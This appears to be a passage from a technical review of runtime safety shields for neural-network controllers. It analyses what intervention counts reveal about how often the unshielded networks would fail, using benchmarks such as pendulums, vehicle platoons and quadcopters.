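These times come from a server processor, and a drone's computer may be many times slower. On a computer ten times slower, the 2019 quadcopter shield would add 2.8 milliseconds per step, but the control loop would take 23 milliseconds and miss its deadline even without the shield. Predictive shields can add much more computing time. Bastani's cart-pole shield took 26 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for the network alone.

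Interventions themselves take hardly any computing time, as also seemed true of the 2019 design on the oscillator. Aegis computes the linear controller's command at every step, whether or not it uses it. Overhead was 1.31 seconds for the smaller cart-pole network, which had 1,133 interventions, and 2.16 seconds for the platoon, which had 17.

One result in the ablation study doesn't fit. The version of Aegis with random thresholds added 3.99 seconds instead of 1.28, although it does the same arithmetic at each step. Shi and colleagues attribute this to overly frequent interventions, but that version intervened only 642 times in 1,000 runs, far too few to triple the overhead. If the timed simulations stopped once the system had settled, a badly tuned shield would make them longer, and the measured overhead would include some lost control performance. However, Shi and colleagues describe a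 fixed 5,000 steps per run, which is evidence against this explanation.

The memory figures probably depend more on the software than on the shields. The 2019 shields used 1.98 megabytes for the quadcopter and 6.70 for the 1.5-metre pendulum, although both systems have two variables. A fourth-degree polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients, which take up 120 bytes in double precision, so nearly all of the memory must hold program code, libraries and temporary data. An engineer who compiled either shield for a small onboard computer could expect it to use far less memory, and the 3.9-fold difference between the two might disappear.

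## Whether rare interventions show that the neural policy was nearly safe

A low intervention count suggests that the shield gets in the network's way only occasionally. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* draws roughly that conclusion: Zhu and colleagues expect a shield that imitates the network to interrupt it seldom, so that the pair performs close to optimally. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the network hardly needed the shield. Written out, that argument has five steps:

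1. The shield seldom intervenes.
2. The shield intervenes whenever the network's action would take the system out of the invariant.
3. So the network seldom tries to leave the invariant.
4. The network can't cause a failure without first taking the system out of the invariant.
5. So the network, left alone, would seldom fail.

Step 2 holds for the Zhu et al. shield but not for Aegis, which never checks an invariant while the system runs. Step 4 is true because the invariant contains every start state and no unsafe state, so any path from a start state to an unsafe state must cross its boundary.

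The argument has problems at steps 3 and 5. Step 3 holds only for the states that the shielded system visited in the test. Step 5 uses "seldom" to mean in few runs, whereas step 1 uses it to mean at few time steps.

### The part that holds

A weaker version of the argument is sound, and it needs no invariant. It rests on the limits introduced with the per-run intervention rate, which have a short proof. Take one shielded run and one unshielded run of the same network, with the same start state and the same disturbances $d_k$. Let $x_k$ be the shielded state at step *k*, $y_k$ the unshielded one, and τ the step of the first intervention. Before τ the shield passes on every action of the network π unchanged. If the two states are equal at some step *k* before τ, then

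$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \big(f(x_k, \pi(x_k)) + d_k\big)\Delta t = y_k + \big(f(y_k, \pi(y_k)) + d_k\big)\Delta t = y_{k+1}$$

The runs start in the same state, so by induction they are identical up to and including step τ. If the shield never intervenes, they are identical throughout.

Now suppose that the unshielded run reaches an unsafe state at step *m*, and that no shielded run ever fails. The shield must have intervened before step *m*, because otherwise the shielded run would have reached the same unsafe state. Every failing run therefore contains at least one intervention. With *F* failing runs, *R* runs with an intervention and *I* interventions in total,

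$$F \le R \le I$$

The per-run intervention rate is an upper limit on the network's failure rate. This makes it useful on real hardware, where measuring failures directly would mean crashing drones. An engineer can instead fly with the shield on and count the flights with an override. The network alone would have failed in at most that many flights.

The proof assumes that the network always chooses the same action in the same state. If its actions are partly random, both runs must use the same random numbers. The proof also assumes that the shield prevents every failure, which not all shields do. If *L* shielded runs fail without any intervention, the limit becomes $F \le R + L$. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), a shield that had to cope with new obstacles succeeded in only 97% of 200 runs in one set-up and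 99% in another. If the remaining runs were collisions, *R* alone would not have been a safe limit.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove a related result for systems with random transitions. Their training method ends the run at the first intervention and gives the network a penalty. Until then, the modified problem has the same dynamics as the real one. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the network's expected reward in the modified problem is within ε of the best possible. Then its chance of failing without the shield is at most ε higher than its chance of failing with it, with both chances weighted toward early steps. This holds because the shield always allows at least one action. A network that triggered the shield with probability above ε could gain more than ε by choosing allowed actions instead, so its reward would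 not be within ε of the best possible.

Only the first intervention in each run enters either proof. Later ones add to *I* but can't tighten the limit.

### Checking the published counts

The 2019 paper and the Aegis paper together contain 29 cases where the network failed at least once and the number of interventions is known. In 28 of them, there were at least as many interventions as failing runs. The two counts are sometimes equal or nearly equal in the 2019 results, with 185 interventions for 182 failures on the quadcopter, 65 for 60 on the pendulum with the 23° limit, and 8 for 8 on the four-car platoon.

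The exception is the 1.5-metre pendulum of Shi and colleagues. The network alone failed in 166 of 1,000 runs, and Aegis prevented every failure with an average of 120 interventions. The two counts can't come from the same runs, because then at least 46 of the failing runs would have had no intervention, which the proof rules out.

Different random starts don't explain the gap either. If the starts came from the same range, the expected number of interventions would still be at least the expected number of failing runs, and a shortfall this large would occur by chance only about once in ten thousand tries. The shielded and unshielded tests may have used different networks or pendulums. Or some runs may have contributed more than one violation to the 166, since Shi and colleagues call it a number of safety violations. In that case, the proof doesn't apply because 166 isn't a count of failing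 runs.

The same check also exposes the contradiction in the docking results of Hamilton and colleagues. It takes a few seconds and doesn't require the code, so it is worth doing on any published table of shield results.

### Rare per step, common per run

For runs of *T* steps, the limit in terms of the per-step intervention rate *r* is

$$\frac{F}{N} \le \frac{I}{N} = T \times r$$

Each run has 5,000 steps, so multiplying the per-step intervention rate by 5,000 gives an upper bound on the failure rate per run. The table gives these bounds for the 2019 benchmarks, capped at 100%.

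| System | Per-step intervention rate | Upper limit on failing runs | Actual failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-car platoon | 0.00016% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Lane keeping | 0.0013% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 0.0013% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Quadcopter | 0.0037% | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| Self-driving | 0.0047% | 23.6% | 6.1% |
| 8-car platoon | 0.022% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Cart-pole | 0.036% | 100% | 4.7% |
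| Oscillator | 1.87% | 100% | 37.1% |

Because a single bad action can end a run, the per-step intervention rate is a poor guide even to which networks fail more often. The shield intervened six times as often per step on the eight-car platoon as on the quadcopter, yet the quadcopter network failed in four and a half times as many runs.

On average in the Aegis tests, the shield replaced about 0.006% of actions, but the networks would have failed in 7.9% of runs without it.

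A per-step intervention rate is enough to conclude that a network fails in at most one run in 1,000 only if the rate is 0.00002% or lower. Even the four-car platoon's rate is eight times this limit. Only the systems with no interventions meet it, and by the rule of three their failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

### Starts chosen to cause failure

The limit also depends on where the runs begin. All the counts above come from random start states, which can miss a small region from which the network always fails. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) searched for such regions in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*. Their pendulum and platoon networks came from the 2019 paper by Zhu and colleagues.

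They took safe runs of a network and searched for nearby states, within a permitted distance, from which the same network would fail. For comparison, they simulated 40,000 random states in the permitted range. The search used Bayesian optimization, which Aegis also uses to find its threshold. For each state along a run, the optimizer simulated ten random variations, then thirty more chosen to minimize the smallest safety margin in the resulting run. The middle column gives the share of these simulated runs that failed.

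| System | Failures, random states | Failures, searched states | Fewer unsafe states with learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.03% | 8.72% | 100% |
| 4-car platoon | 0.01% | 3.82% | 94.71% |
| 8-car platoon | 0.72% | 4.13% | 100% |
| Helicopter | 0.00% | 0.26% | 100% |
| F-16 aircraft | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.69% |

On the pendulum, the search raised the failure rate almost 300-fold. The pendulum's network was also worse under search than the eight-car platoon's, which had been by far the worst under random testing. The helicopter network failed in at most two of 40,000 random tests but in about one of every 385 runs under search.

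The rates from the optimizer's search show that dangerous states exist close to the network's normal path. They aren't probabilities of failure in ordinary use, because once the optimizer finds a bad state, it tends to sample near it again, which inflates the rate.

The last column covers a different kind of shield, one without a proof. Xiong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize dangerous states and a second network to take over in them. They then repeated the search on the shielded system and found far fewer unsafe states, or none.

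Their results table has no intervention counts, but the proof above gives a minimum. If a verified shield had run from the same searched pendulum states, and its guarantee covered them, it would have had to intervene in at least 8.72% of the runs. With the same network, the minimum for the random states would be 0.03%.

Failure rates in random tests also differ sharply from those of 2019. The pendulum network failed in 4.1% or 6.0% of 1,000 runs in 2019, depending on the safety limits, but in 0.03% of the random tests by Xiong and colleagues. They let the pendulum start at up to 0.3 radians (17°) instead of 20°, and simulated 200 steps instead of 5,000. If most failing starts lay in the corners of the wider range, the narrower one would have removed many of them. This may not fully explain the difference, because the test procedures differed too.

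Changes in the physical system also make interventions more frequent. In the 2019 tests, a heavier pendulum and an added obstacle on the road raised the counts into the thousands or higher. In the recent tests with new obstacles, the shield intervened 241 to 1,354 times per 200 runs, or 1.2 to 6.8 times per run, depending on the benchmark and the layout. An obstacle that stays in place triggers the shield on every run that passes it.

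### Counts on corrected paths

After the first intervention, the shielded run and the unshielded run part ways. From then on, the test records how the network behaves in states to which the shield has brought it. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) builds this into its definition of the intervention rate:

$$\text{rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d^{\text{shielded}}}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(\pi(x) \text{ is not allowed in state } x)\,\big]$$

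Here $d^{\text{shielded}}$ is the distribution of states that the system visits with the shield on, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The paper treats a high rate as a sign that the shield and network are badly matched, which is reasonable and claims less than a judgment of the network itself. Judging how the network would do alone would require the distribution of states that it visits without the shield.

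Two neural networks can trigger the same number of shield interventions but differ greatly in how often they would fail without the shield. For example, two networks might each try to push a pendulum out of the invariant once per run. Without the shield, the first would catch the pendulum a moment later, and the second would let it fall. Over 1,000 runs, the shield would intervene 1,000 times on each network, but without it the first would fail in none of the runs and the second in all 1,000.

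The choice of correction also affects the count, by as much as half in the cruise-control test of Brorholt and colleagues.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) makes the dependence on visited states explicit. The researchers first prove part of the state space safe for the network itself, and switch on the shield only in the rest. The override rate is then a product:

$$\text{override rate} = P(\text{uncertified state}) \times P(\text{unsafe action} \mid \text{uncertified state})$$

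Indoor navigation had a smaller certified region than outdoor navigation but a lower override rate. Besides the region's size, the rate depends on how often the robot enters uncertified states and how often the network proposes an unsafe action there.

This design includes a proof about the network in the certified region, so the low override rate is not the only evidence that the network is safe.

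### One network, several shields

For any network, however dangerous, there is a shield that never overrides it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes two such shields. The transparent shield allows every action and, according to the thesis, is generally not correct, meaning that it doesn't guarantee safety. The other is built from the network itself and allows only what the network would do anyway.

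The 2019 synthesis lies between such a shield and an independent one. Its search rewards programs that imitate the network, so a low intervention count partly reflects successful imitation. But the program must also pass a safety proof, which the two extreme shields would fail. However closely it imitates the network, a sound shield must intervene in at least as many runs as the network alone would make unsafe.

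A shield can override a network often even if the network would never fail on its own, so a cautious shield can make a safe network look dangerous. Suppose a network steers a car without ever failing, weaving gently up to 1.2 metres to either side of the centreline on a road with canals 2 metres from the centreline. A shield whose invariant ends at 1 metre would override the network in every run, while one whose invariant ends at 1.3 metres would never override it.

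Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum networks and Bastani's cart-pole network stayed safe without a shield in 200-step runs, but their shields still overrode them.

A perfectly permissive shield, like the ones Koenighofer and colleagues describe for finite systems, would remove this ambiguity. Without random disturbances, its first intervention in a run would mean that the network was about to make failure inevitable. *R* would then equal *F*, except in runs where the failure would have come after the test ended. For any other sound shield, *R* − *F* is the number of runs in which it interrupted a network that would have finished safely.

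Using a cautious shield in training can also lower the learned policy's reward, by an amount the shield's designers can estimate. Wagener and colleagues prove that a rule that would override the best possible policy in 1% of runs reduces reward by at most 2% of the maximum, on top of any shortfall in the learning itself. Among the safest rules, the one built on the safest possible backup policy leaves the network the most room to explore.

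*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) measures shields separately from the network. It compares several shields on the same models and reports each shielded agent's safety alongside the share of actions the shield allows. That share makes an intervention count easier to interpret, because few interventions from a shield that allows only a small share of actions are better evidence that the network was nearly safe than few interventions from one that allows nearly everything.

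### The necessary interventions

Shi and colleagues tried to separate useful overrides from needless ones by counting how many were necessary. They report that the necessary share was higher for Aegis than for the 2019 method on every system, by 10.2% on average.

The wording could mean either percentage points or a relative increase. If the 2019 method's share were 40%, Aegis's would be about 50% under the first reading and about 44% under the second.

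Their other tables give a minimum for the share, which is *F*/*I*, as on the road benchmarks. Averaged over the eight systems, this minimum is 40% for the 2019 method and 50% for Aegis, with the impossible value for the 1.5-metre pendulum capped at 100%. The gap is 10.0 points, so percentage points seem the more natural reading, but this is weak evidence because the true shares may be well above the minimum. A relative increase is still possible if the 2019 method's average share was at least 45%.

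Aegis had an advantage on this measure because its threshold search rewards a high share of necessary interventions, which the 2019 synthesis doesn't consider. Aegis was therefore tuned on nearly the same quantity that the comparison measures. That is legitimate for a shield meant to be permissive, but it makes a gain of this size unsurprising.

Intervention counts are also a poor measure of how safe the networks are. Aegis averaged 313 interventions and the 2019 method averaged 473, but their networks had the same failure counts, so the difference comes entirely from the shields.

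The experimenters could make the measurement informative about the network by testing only the first intervention in each run. That intervention is necessary exactly when the unshielded run fails, so the number of necessary first interventions equals *F*. Later necessary interventions arise in states that the network might never have reached by itself, so including them makes the result less clear.

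### Figures that would support the claim

A report that calls a network nearly safe on the strength of rare overrides should give the following:

1. The number of runs with at least one intervention, together with the number of runs, their length and the range of start states. A claim of at most one failure in 1,000 runs, at 95% confidence, needs about 3,000 runs without an intervention.
2. The number of failures of the same network from the same start states with the shield off, or the number of necessary first interventions.
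3. The spread of interventions across runs, including the longest stretch of consecutive overrides. This would have answered most of the open questions about the cart-pole.
4. The same counts under a second shield, or the share of actions that the shield allows.
5. The failure and intervention counts from start states chosen to cause failure, and with the physical system slightly altered.

The search for bad start states has to be repeated for every network. In one comparison by Xiong and colleagues, on a simulated hopping robot, only 13% of the states that made one network fail also made another fail.
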